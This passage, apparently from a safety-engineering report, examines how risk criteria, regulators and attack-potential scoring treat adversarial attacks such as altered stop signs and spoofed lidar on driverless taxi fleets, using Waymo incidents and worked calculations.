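HSE took this approach to cyber attacks on plants that handle dangerous substances. Its *Cyber security* treats the protection of control systems as part of the plant's overall safety. HSE (2019) told site operators to apply relevant good practice, and condensed several sources into one guide, OG86, to give inspectors a consistent benchmark. One source was IEC 62443, the family of standards whose draft arithmetic Braband criticised. Purewal's slides for the tank storage industry describe OG86 as "one means to demonstrate ALARP".

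This is a good answer to the missing frequency, and an assessor can check before release whether the developer has followed a written list. It works less well when attackers adapt. Purewal also warns in the slides that cyber risk changes rapidly, and the IET, a British engineering institution, headed a section of its code of practice "Reasonably practicable risk reduction is not easily defined for cyber security". Lidar fingerprinting might have counted as good practice in 2023, but two years later a redesigned attack largely defeated it on the test bench.

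There is also little settled practice on stickers and spoofed lidar. HSE accepts that decisions become harder where good practice is missing or out of date, and the developer then has to go back to weighing costs and benefits. Complying with good practice shows only that the developer has done what others do, and the whole industry may be using detectors that the same sticker defeats. A safety case that relies on good practice should therefore name the version of the list, the attacks it covers, and the published result that would make the developer stop relying on it.

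### The human baseline under attack

GAMAB and positive risk balance judge risk by comparison rather than against a fixed limit. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace positive risk balance to a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing needs "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission accepted unavoidable residual risks on that condition, and the German car industry has since adopted the idea. For an automated taxi fleet, the two criteria lead to nearly the same comparison, because the fleet mostly replaces human-driven taxis.

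Those drivers are vulnerable too. A bright laser can dazzle them, and a missing stop sign can mislead them, as the Tampa case suggests. A fair comparison includes attacks on both sides:

taxi accidents + Σ(attacks × deaths per attack on taxis) ≤ human accidents + Σ(attacks × deaths per attack on human drivers)

The sum covers every type of attack, so it needs an attack rate for each. A developer could instead compare the two terms for one attack at a time. If taxis and human drivers face the attack equally often, the rate cancels out, and the developer only has to show that the attack does no more harm to a taxi than to a human driver. To give an assessor evidence before release, the developer could have taxis and volunteer drivers pass the same altered signs on a test track.

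| Attack | Effect on a human driver | Effect on a taxi | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed stop sign | May drive straight through | May still stop if the sign is on its map | Taxi could do better |
| Sticker on a stop sign | Still recognises the sign | May miss it | Taxi does worse |
| False lidar returns | None | May brake for nothing or miss a pedestrian | Taxi does worse |

Applied strictly, this test would keep every driverless vehicle off the road. Human drivers have no lidar to spoof, so their baseline risk from that attack is zero, and a vehicle with any weakness to it would not pass. The assumption of equal exposure also fails, because nobody has a reason to print an adversarial sticker until there are vehicles that it fools.

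Comparing only the totals has the opposite fault. The fleet's benchmark is 3 deaths a year, so each accidental death that the taxis avoid makes room for more deaths from attacks. At 0.035 deaths per week-long sticker attack, the criterion leaves this much room:

| Reduction in accidental deaths | Deaths left for attacks | Week-long sticker attacks allowed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 42 |
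| 90% | 2.7 | 77 |

As the taxis get better at avoiding accidents, the operator may tolerate more successful attacks. A fleet that halved accidental deaths and then suffered 40 attacks would still pass, with 2.9 deaths against a limit of 3. The total would not show that its vehicles had a weakness no human driver shares.

### Whether fewer deaths are enough

Koopman and Widen regard positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They wrote mainly about accidents, but most of their reasons also apply to attacks. Their example of a "risk subsidy" closely matches the 40 hidden attacks. In it, automated vehicles have a 10% lower death rate than the national fleet, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, and the computer driver itself makes the vehicles more dangerous. Something like this may already have happened. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early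 adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% higher crash rate with the feature on than with it off, although the cars still did much better than the average American vehicle.

The uncertainty in the baseline can also be larger than the risk that attacks add. Koopman and Widen report that death rates per mile in Pennsylvania differ by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. Koopman (2024) reports in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* that death rates differ by a factor of 3.4 between American states, and that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old. If the fair baseline for the taxis were a fifth of the national figure, the fleet's allowance would fall from 3 deaths a year to 0.6, and a fleet with 1.5 accidental deaths would exceed it even without attacks.

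Koopman and Widen also object to moving risk from one group to another. They cite a European Commission ethics report, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. A sticker on a stop sign mostly endangers pedestrians and people in crossing traffic, who may never have taken a driverless taxi. Courts do not excuse a homicide because the defendant has saved other lives, and Koopman and Widen would not excuse a taxi for running a stop sign just because its fleet is safe on average.

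In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives an extreme example in which American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding driverless car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject that outcome, and calls such patterns risk hot spots. Instead of judging safety by total deaths alone, he wants to require vehicles to meet several thresholds, including one for harm to vulnerable groups and one for obeying the rules of the road.

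People who think a lower total is enough can answer that delay also causes deaths, as Kalra and Groves, two RAND Corporation researchers, argued in 2017 about waiting for nearly perfect vehicles. Koopman and Widen credit them with popularising the view that being 10% better than human drivers is enough to deploy. The argument is strong for the taxis. A fleet that halves accidental deaths saves 1.5 lives a year, and attackers would have to succeed about 43 times a year to cancel that out. A regulator who delays the fleet for a year because of attacks that may never happen loses the chance to save those 1.5 lives. The lives saved are worth no less because the people are hard to identify, while the victim of a sticker attack would be on the news.

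Much of Koopman's case is a prediction about what the public will accept, which he supports largely with imagined outcomes. The defenders have the stronger argument when the only choice is between the current fleet and no fleet, but the developer of a vehicle with a known weakness can usually fix it. A total below 3 deaths does not justify leaving a cheap fix undone, and Koopman and Widen expect such avoidable patterns of harm to provoke a reaction. Koopman does not ask for perfection and would let a vehicle onto the road once it met every threshold. A developer could satisfy both sides fairly well by showing a lower total and, separately, a ceiling on the harm from each known attack.

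### Unreasonable risk in the United States

American law already regulates vehicle safety one defect at a time. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no regulator approves them before release. NHTSA can order a recall afterwards if a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In one recall, Tesla had to correct cars that did not stop completely at stop signs. Koopman and Widen point out that recalls address specific faults and that banning a vehicle for its overall crash rate would be a dramatic departure.

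Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02 (NHTSA, 2016) explains how the agency applies the test to automated vehicles, though it does not have the force of law. A significant number of failures ordinarily shows that a defect exists, but when engineers know the cause of a hazard in software, NHTSA considers the defect to exist even if nothing has failed yet. The risk is then unreasonable if the defect is likely to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths.

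NHTSA applies a lower threshold for calling a defect safety-related when the hazard is serious, based on a 1977 appeal court ruling known as *Carburetors*. General Motors had sold cars with carburettors that could cause engine fires. The court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries from a defect so clearly dangerous was unreasonably large. NHTSA reads the ruling to mean that a defect creating a serious hazard is safety-related if at least some harm will occur in future, even if nobody has been hurt yet or the expected number of injuries is falling. It adds that a low potential frequency may carry less weight when the hazard is substantial.

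This criterion suits attacks better than the others because it requires much less than a rate. A taxi that drives through a stop sign is a serious hazard, and engineers know the cause once the sticker is published. But in *Carburetors* nobody disputed that the defect existed or that more fires would follow. A taxi developer could dispute both, arguing that the detector meets its specification and that no one may ever use the sticker. The developer and NHTSA would still be arguing about whether an attack will happen, even though neither would have to estimate how often.

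In its draft of the bulletin, NHTSA (2016) had proposed in April a way to settle that argument. It listed five factors for judging a cybersecurity vulnerability:

1. how much time has passed since its discovery;
2. how much expertise an attacker needs;
3. how accessible knowledge of the system is;
4. how long or short the opportunity to exploit it is;
5. how specialised the equipment has to be.

Security engineers use much the same factors to score the effort an attack needs. NHTSA intended to use these factors to help assess "the overall probability" of an attack, even without a documented incident, because it reasoned that hackers would foreseeably try to exploit vulnerabilities. It would have given that probability more weight after a confirmed incident.

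The factors describe how easy an attack is, which only partly determines how likely it is. Unscrewing a stop sign has always been easy, but how often it happens still depends on how many people want to do it. An attack can also suddenly become easier when someone publishes a sticker pattern that works.

None of the five factors appears in the September text. Commenters had asked for more review of software and cybersecurity, so NHTSA left cybersecurity to future guidance but maintained that the subject was still within its authority. It also dropped "malicious cybersecurity attack" from its examples of harm and kept fire and stalling. The September text also omits a sentence that may matter more for stickers. Under the April draft, which cited an earlier case, failures counted as a defect only if they were attributable to the vehicle "rather than the driver or the road conditions", and a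 developer might well describe an altered sign as a road condition. The court decision behind that sentence still stands.

In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it. The company knew of no injuries or accidents from such an attack, and said it had found no defect and was acting out of caution. The recall shows that a demonstration can be enough to make a manufacturer repair its vehicles, even without a criminal attack. It is a weaker precedent for stickers, because the Jeep attack worked from miles away and gave access to the controls, whereas a sticker affects only vehicles that pass it.

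NHTSA has since addressed perception attacks directly, though only in voluntary guidance. In the 2022 edition of its cybersecurity best practices, the agency asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, jammed or spoofed lidar and radar, and blinded cameras. It does not state how much risk from these attacks is acceptable.

The unreasonable-risk test applies after release, so on its own it gives an assessor nothing to check beforehand. A developer can still prepare for it by keeping a list of published attacks, testing the current software against each one, and setting a deadline for fixing any vulnerabilities found. The deadline also matters because, according to the September bulletin, NHTSA may treat a failure to provide secure updates as a defect in its own right if the failure creates a safety risk.

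## Calculating risk when one attack works on the whole fleet

When a company recalls a robotaxi for a software fault, the recall often covers the whole fleet because every vehicle runs the same software. For the same reason, a published sticker pattern that fools one vehicle can fool the whole fleet. The usual benchmark, a death rate per mile, is an average. To estimate how far one year's deaths may differ from that average, an analyst also has to make an assumption about how crashes are correlated.

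The usual assumption is independence, meaning that a crash involving one taxi doesn't change the chance of a crash involving another. If the fleet averages m deaths a year and each fatal crash kills one person, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k deaths:

P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ ÷ k!

Treating each vehicle's failures as independent works well for most accidents. When a pedestrian steps out in front of one taxi, taxis on other streets are in no more danger than before. But the assumption doesn't hold for correlated failures, which many vehicles share because they use the same software and sensors. If a sticker fools one taxi, it will probably fool the next one too.

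### Two fleets with 3 deaths a year

Two hypothetical fleets both average 3 deaths a year. In one, all the deaths come from independent crashes. The other never has a fatal accident but faces a 1% chance each year of an attack campaign that kills 300 people.

| | Independent crashes | Rare campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of a year without deaths | 5% | 99% |
| Chance of 20 or more deaths in a year | About 1 in 12 billion | 1% |
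| Chance of ten years without deaths | About 1 in 10 trillion | 90% |

A regulator who watched both fleets for ten years would probably see about 30 deaths in the first and none in the second, and would conclude that the second was much safer.

Someone who only counts lives could be indifferent between the two fleets, since a death in a campaign is no worse than a death in an accident. But the two averages rest on very different evidence. Thirty deaths in ten years are enough to estimate the first fleet's rate to within roughly a third, while the 1% annual chance of a campaign against the second fleet is a guess. If the right figure is 3%, the second fleet averages 9 deaths a year, and there is still a 74% chance that ten years of records show no campaign.

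### Frequency curves and beta factors

Engineers in the chemical industry use a frequency–number curve, or F–N curve, to tell such cases apart. For each number of deaths N, it shows how often an event kills N or more people. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets such a limit for major industrial sites, where an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Like HSE's limits on individual risk, this limit is not meant for traffic, but the campaign's frequency of 1 in 100 a year would be 50 times the limit. Independent crashes that kill one person each would not count toward it.

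The result depends on what the analyst counts as one event. If each of the 300 deaths is entered as a separate crash, both fleets average three single-death events a year and their curves are identical. A safety case that uses an F–N curve should therefore count as one event all the harm that an attack method causes before the fleet stops being vulnerable to it. The analyst also can't get the frequency of attacks from the curve.

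Reliability engineers have a different tool for shared failures, the beta-factor model, which they developed for redundant equipment such as backup pumps. It assumes that a fixed share β of a component's failures hits all the copies at once. If each of two components fails with probability p, then approximately:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

The beta-factor model is useful for a taxi whose camera and lidar are supposed to back each other up. If each sensor's failure probability, p, is 1 in 1,000 and the failures are fully independent, both fail once in a million. If only 5% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause (β = 5%), both fail about once in 20,000, almost entirely because of that cause.

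The beta-factor model fits a fleet less well than it fits backup pumps. Two backup pumps cause harm only if both fail, so a shared cause raises the expected harm. A taxi can kill somebody without any other taxi failing, so for a given average number of failures, correlation doesn't change the average number of deaths but makes the number vary more from year to year. The model also doesn't give the size of the shared event. If β is 1%, shared causes account for 0.03 of the 3 expected deaths a year, which could mean 30 deaths once in 1,000 years or 300 once in 10,000. Engineers also estimate β from failure records and design checklists, whereas an attacker searches for the weakness that all the taxis share.

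### How far a sticker campaign scales

A sticker affects only the taxis that drive past it, and somebody has to put it up. The expected harm from a campaign can therefore be built up from five factors:

Harm = sites × fleet passes per site per day × chance of success × chance of serious harm given success × days until the fleet responds

Suppose attackers alter 20 stop signs that the taxis each pass 100 times a day. The sticker works on 30% of passes, one missed sign in 1,000 leads to serious harm, and the operator responds after ten days:

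20 × 100 × 0.3 × 0.001 × 10 = 6

The 1 in 1,000 matches the earlier figures if one crash in five seriously injures someone. Six serious injuries then correspond to about 30 crashes and, at one death per 100 crashes, 0.3 deaths. Changing one factor at a time gives:

| Factor | Starting value | Lower value and harm | Higher value and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 20 | 1 site: 0.3 | 200 sites: 60 |
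| Passes per site per day | 100 | 10: 0.6 | 300: 18 |
| Chance of success | 0.3 | 0.03: 0.6 | 1: 20 |
| Chance of serious harm given success | 0.001 | 0.0001: 0.6 | 0.01: 60 |
| Time until response | 10 days | 1 hour: 0.025 | 44 days: 26 |

A few people could attack twenty sites. The three people convicted in Florida admitted stealing about that many signs. At 15 minutes a sign, including travel, one person would need five hours for 20 signs and 500 hours for 2,000. Attackers would also run out of busy junctions, so each extra site would add less harm than the formula implies.

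These limits make 300 deaths from stickers very unlikely. Even if every one of the roughly 1.4 million stop signs the fleet encounters each day carried a sticker for ten days, the same figures would give about 200 deaths. The death toll of the second fleet in the comparison would require an attack that is more lethal per success, or one that spreads without anybody visiting each site, for instance through a hacked network of advertising screens.

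A successful laser attack does more harm on average than a successful sticker attack. If a laser at one crossing hides pedestrians on 90% of 100 vehicle passes a day, and one success in 100 ends in serious harm, it causes 0.9 serious injuries a day, compared with 0.6 from all 20 stickers combined. But each site needs its own expensive device, which the attacker must either leave there or stay to operate.

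The average of 6 also doesn't show that the outcomes are correlated. In the tests on production cars, each combination of sticker and car either worked on every run or failed on every run. If the 0.3 means a 30% chance that the pattern works on the fleet's software at all, the campaign causes either 20 serious injuries or none.

### Response time in practice

The attacker chooses the sites, and so largely controls how often taxis pass them. The harm from a missed sign depends largely on traffic and speed. The developer can lower the attack's chance of success before release, but an adaptive attacker works to raise it again. Of these factors, the operator has most control over response time, which an attacker can do little to lengthen except by making the attack hard to notice.

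The operator is also likely to notice a larger campaign sooner. Suppose the operator's monitoring system flags one missed sign in 100. The 20 stickers cause 600 misses a day, so the first flag comes after about four hours on average. A single sticker causes 30 a day, so the first flag takes more than three days. In both cases about 100 misses have happened by then, with an expected 0.1 serious injuries. The number of sites matters mainly between that flag and the operator's response, when the 20 stickers together add an expected 0.6 serious injuries a day.

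A response can be slow even when nobody is trying to hide the problem. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many confirmation requests at once that the replies were delayed.

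Waymo's data, which The Voice of San Francisco cites, show 1,593 stoppages during the outage. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this is probably the number of stoppages, because Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the Bay Area fleet at just over 800. People had to retrieve taxis by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

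The taxis correctly detected that the lights were dark. They failed together because they followed the same rule and relied on the same remote staff. In an invented example, each of 800 taxis needs two minutes of help every five hours, so about five need it at any moment and a staff of 15 will rarely fall behind. If a third of the taxis ask at once, those 15 people have 267 requests to handle. An attacker who altered signs across a city might overload the staff in the same way, just when the operator needed them to deal with the attack.

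The power failed at about 2:30 p.m., and the first complaint about a stalled Waymo came moments later, according to Lightsource. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that Waymo was still serving the city at 4 p.m. and paused service at 6 p.m., after posts about stalled taxis had filled social media.

Other responses took from minutes to weeks. When six Waymos got stuck on a closed freeway ramp in April 2024, the company told The San Francisco Standard that it had cleared the lanes within 30 minutes and sent other taxis another way (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024). After a taxi met a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps on all affected vehicles the same day (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). A month later it suspended service in four cities over extreme weather and taxis driving into floods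 (SFist, 2026), so the same-day changes had not solved the problem.

A fault involving school buses took longer to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* dates the faulty software release to 20 August 2025, an incident to 22 September, and the corrected release to 5 November. The response to a problem with freeway roadworks was similarly slow. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymos in Phoenix drove into closed construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and seven more drove between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo had suspended freeway service by 22 May and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

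| Event | Response | Time from first known incident | Serious injuries at 0.6 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed ramp, 2024 | Lanes cleared, other taxis rerouted | 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| Power cut, 2025 | Service paused | 3.5 hours | 0.09 |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Interim limits on all affected vehicles | Within a day | Up to 0.6 |
| Freeway roadworks, 2026 | Freeway service suspended | About 41 days | 25 |
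| School buses, 2025 | Corrected software released | 44 days | 26 |

The last column applies the sticker example to each delay and does not measure the harm in the real events. The quick responses changed where or whether the taxis drove, while the slowest, the school-bus response, changed the software.

The software fix for roadworks did not last either. Waymos began returning to freeways on 29 July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and in November three of them entered another closure near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

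California now also regulates response time. Emergency officials can order a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. An assessor can test before release whether a company can meet this limit, but the two minutes start only after somebody has recognised the attack.

### The cost of grounding a fleet

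The surest quick response is to take every taxi off the road, which would lose roughly $1.2 million in revenue a day for a fleet of 5,000. Waymo has over 4,000 vehicles and yearly revenue above $350 million, or about $240 per vehicle per day, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian article that draws on reporting by Fast Company. The revenue figure may lag behind the fleet's growth, so the real loss could be higher.

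The 20 stickers are expected to cause 0.03 deaths a day, a daily loss of about $430,000 at the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. Multiplying by ALARP's factor of 3 gives $1.3 million, barely more than the revenue lost by grounding the fleet. Counting serious injuries would strengthen the case for grounding.

Grounding the fleet also leads to deaths if the taxis are safer than the drivers who replace them. A fleet that saves 1.5 lives a year saves 0.004 a day. Stopping it for a day therefore saves more lives than it loses if the chance that the campaign is real exceeds about 14%. Waiting for certainty means acting too late, but grounding the fleet at every report lets anyone who can print an attack pattern impose a loss of $1.2 million a day.

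Partial measures keep more of the service running. Waymo said in November that it was still providing over half a million trips a week on surface streets while its taxis stayed off freeways. The taxis in the example could avoid the affected junctions, or stop wherever the map shows a stop sign. How the taxis stop also matters, because a fleet that halts in its lanes would repeat the problems of the power cut. On the evening of the power cut, Waymo told its taxis to pull over and brought them back to the depots in waves.

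Delay can cost far more than a few days' revenue. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian. Regulators then revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's crash record is very good. By the end of June 2026 its taxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark. Waymo gives more detail for the first 220.6 million miles, up to March:

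| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |

These are the company's own figures, but they use crash reports it must file with NHTSA and methods from its peer-reviewed papers. The paper by Kusano and colleagues, the latest of these discussed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covers 56.7 million miles. IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, also found in Waymo's favour in an independent analysis reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

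Waymo's crash statistics do not bound the risk from an attack campaign. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with a Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent, but a single attack could cause crashes across the fleet. The intervals describe how much the crash count could vary by chance under unchanged conditions, and a new attack changes those conditions. Driving more miles each year doesn't help either, because evidence about new attacks accumulates with time rather than mileage.

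Waymo has also had so few serious crashes that an attack could cause several more without ending its positive risk balance. The human benchmark for 220.6 million miles is about 50 serious crashes, and Waymo had about 3. Six more from the sticker campaign would triple its count to about 9, which is still 82% below the benchmark.

These figures leave out some correlated failures. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeways where the taxis drove into roadworks. Waymo also said that the November encounters on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and a crash rate doesn't include shared errors that cause no crash. To learn about correlated failure, a developer should count incidents in which several vehicles made the same mistake within a few days, whether or not they crashed.

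### Running different software on different taxis

If identical software is the problem, the developer could install one detector in half the taxis and a different one in the other half. Let t be the chance that a sticker designed for one also works on the other. The campaign's expected harm becomes:

6 × (½ + t/2)

| Transfer between detectors | Serious injuries |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| 6.67%, as on the four production cars | 3.2 |
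| 51.6%, as between research models | 4.5 |
| Complete | 6.0 |

But two detectors also give attackers two targets. If each has a 1% yearly chance of being defeated by an attack campaign, and attacks don't transfer, the fleet's 1% chance of 300 deaths becomes about a 2% chance of 150. The average is still 3 deaths a year. Diversity between vehicles makes a catastrophe smaller but more frequent, which helps on an F–N curve but doesn't help meet a net risk criterion.

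The calculation also assumes that the detectors have separate weaknesses. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification, ran a million tests on the resulting programs, and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Detectors trained on similar pictures of similar roads may well behave the same way. An adaptive attacker can also design one sticker to fool both detectors, and a laser that overwhelms the lidar works regardless of the software that processes the lidar's data. Waymo's flood recall covered both its fifth and sixth generations of driving system, so a newer generation did not guarantee a different weakness.

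Diversity also slows validation. Each version drives only half the miles, so showing that its death rate is no higher than the human benchmark would take two years without a death instead of one. Adding a second, different check to every taxi, such as a map of stop signs, is usually better because it lowers an attack's chance of success across the whole fleet. The map check fails where the map is out of date, as it may be at roadworks.

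Running a different software version on each half of the fleet makes it easier to ground taxis. If an attack works on only one version, the operator can stop the taxis that run it, lose $600,000 a day instead of $1.2 million, and keep carrying passengers in the rest. The operator should then be more willing to stop those taxis early, provided someone has already tested the published sticker on both versions.

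## Claiming safety against a bounded attacker

The estimates for attack campaigns all required guessing how often people will attack. A developer can avoid that guess by naming a class of attacker and claiming that the vehicle withstands everyone in it. Makers of safes already make this kind of claim. A safe with a 30-minute rating has held out for 30 minutes against testers with a listed set of tools, and the rating isn't meant to predict how many burglars will try.

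For the taxis, the claim might be that nobody with a printer and an ordinary computer can hide a stop sign from them. This claim is conditional, and its value depends on how precisely the developer describes the attacker and on who takes responsibility for stronger attackers.

### Five factors and their points

Security engineers usually describe an attacker by attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a manual for people who evaluate the security of products such as smart cards. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, includes a version of it as one of three example methods, and NHTSA's 2016 draft listed much the same factors. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, give the example points from the vehicle standard:

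| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

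Elapsed time covers finding the weakness as well as developing and carrying out the attack. The window of opportunity describes how easily, and for how long, the attacker can reach the target. The analyst adds the five numbers, and a higher total means a harder attack. The two standards use different names for the totals, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, show for ISO/IEC 18045:

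| Total | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) | Attack potential needed (ISO/IEC 18045) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | High | Basic |
| 10–13 | High | Enhanced-basic |
| 14–19 | Medium | Moderate |
| 20–24 | Low | High |
| 25 or more | Very low | Beyond high |

"High" is unfavorable to the developer in the second column but favorable in the third. An assessor can also use the totals to look up what a claim about a given class of attacker means. A developer who claims that the taxis withstand attackers with moderate attack potential is claiming that every attack that works on them scores at least 20.

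### What happens when somebody publishes the sticker

Suppose an expert needs five months and some restricted information about the taxis' detector to design a sticker that hides stop signs from it. Someone then posts a printable file of the sticker online.

| Factor | Before | Points | After | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months | 17 | Up to a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
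| Knowledge of the target | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | Very low feasibility | 27 | High feasibility | 1 |

The attack's feasibility rating moves from the lowest band to the highest, although the taxis have not changed. Analysts then combine this rating with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. For an impact one step below the most severe, the example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a risk of 1 before the file appears and 4 afterwards.

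Breier and Hou describe the same jump for attacks on a vehicle's chips. The first attacker may spend weeks or months studying a component, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. The scale amplifies this difference because it assigns 4 points for an elapsed time of a month but 17 for anything between one month and six. Before publication, a sticker that took the expert 40 days would score 27, the same as one that took five months, but one that took 30 days would score 14 and rate medium.

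Feasibility ratings are more stable for attacks that need unusual equipment. An expert who follows published instructions for the laser attack on lidar might need a month (4 points for time and 6 for expertise), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and bespoke equipment (7). The total is 21, so feasibility would still be low. If somebody sold the device ready to use, a layman might need only a day, the same window and specialised equipment. The total would then be 8, which is high feasibility.

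A limit on the attacker's skill is therefore weak protection when attackers can use attacks designed by others. A teenager may put up the sticker after a university researcher with no wish to hurt anyone designed it. Researchers have the expertise and the time, and their careers depend on publishing. For attacks that need no special equipment, the developer should set the bound by the strongest team likely to publish. Several experts who work for more than six months score 27 on expertise and time alone. That score is in the last band, which has no upper limit, so the rating would not distinguish them from an even stronger team.

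Smart card evaluators partly remedy this by scoring the effort to find an attack separately from the effort to repeat it, according to Breier and Hou. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* notes that the Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, dropped it with version 3.1. An assessor needs to see the 1 as well as the 27 to learn that only the lack of a recipe protects the taxis.

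For chips, Breier and Hou propose that analysts use a follower's score until the developer has evidence that a component resists attack. For the sticker, analysts would enter a 1 from the start. The developer could then improve the rating only by showing that stickers don't work on the taxis, not by arguing that nobody has made one yet.

### Different methods, different ratings

The other two example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 are simpler. One rates feasibility only by the attack's route, with high for network access, medium for adjacent, low for local and very low for physical. The other multiplies four exploitability values. Breier and Hou calculate that this product cannot exceed 0.91 for an attack that needs physical access, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore give every attack that needs physical access the lowest rating, however easy it is.

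Car companies also use a method called HEAVENS, which leaves out elapsed time, and the older EVITA, for which Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10 points for up to six months instead of 17. The sticker's rating depends heavily on which method the analyst picks:

| Method | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434, attack potential | 27, very low | 1, high |
| EVITA points, same bands | 20, low | 1, high |
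| HEAVENS | 4, medium | 1, high |
| ISO/SAE 21434, route of attack (physical) | Very low | Very low |

An analyst could fairly object that "physical" is the wrong category, because someone who puts a sticker on a sign never touches the vehicle. But a developer who wanted a reassuring answer could choose the method in the last row and never have to revise it.

Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, found much better agreement between HEAVENS and attack potential. They compared the two methods for all 256 combinations of the four factors that both use. The ratings matched in 189 cases and never differed by more than one band. But they filled in the missing elapsed time as half the sum of the other four scores. For the unpublished sticker that gives 5 points instead of 17, so their comparison could not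 reveal a two-band gap like the one in the table.

People using the same method also give different ratings. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who report from within the industry that attack-potential ratings are inconsistent and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. Röttgermann and colleagues also expect experts to differ, and accept that no points system can correct for this.

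Rating the sticker attack's window of opportunity anywhere from "unlimited" to "difficult" doesn't change its feasibility, which is very low before publication and high afterwards. Development time matters far more, but before publication only people who have already made a working sticker know how long that takes.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rate the sticker between these extremes in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, which examines camera-based perception in highly automated vehicles. In one scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to be physically close, and the resulting risk as high. They give the same ratings to a crafted object placed in the scene. They rate the feasibility of slipping manipulated images into the network's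 training data as high.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement and are not based on incident data or a panel of experts. A medium feasibility rating is sensible when the rater does not know whether a working pattern is in circulation. But it is too vague for a safety case, because the assessor needs to know what the raters assumed about publication.

### Keeping the rating up to date

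If a rating can change overnight, someone has to watch for changes. ISO/SAE (2021) state in the introduction to the vehicle standard that one aim of the standard is to help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods". UN Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment before new types of vehicle can be approved in the countries that apply it, and it requires manufacturers to keep the assessment current.

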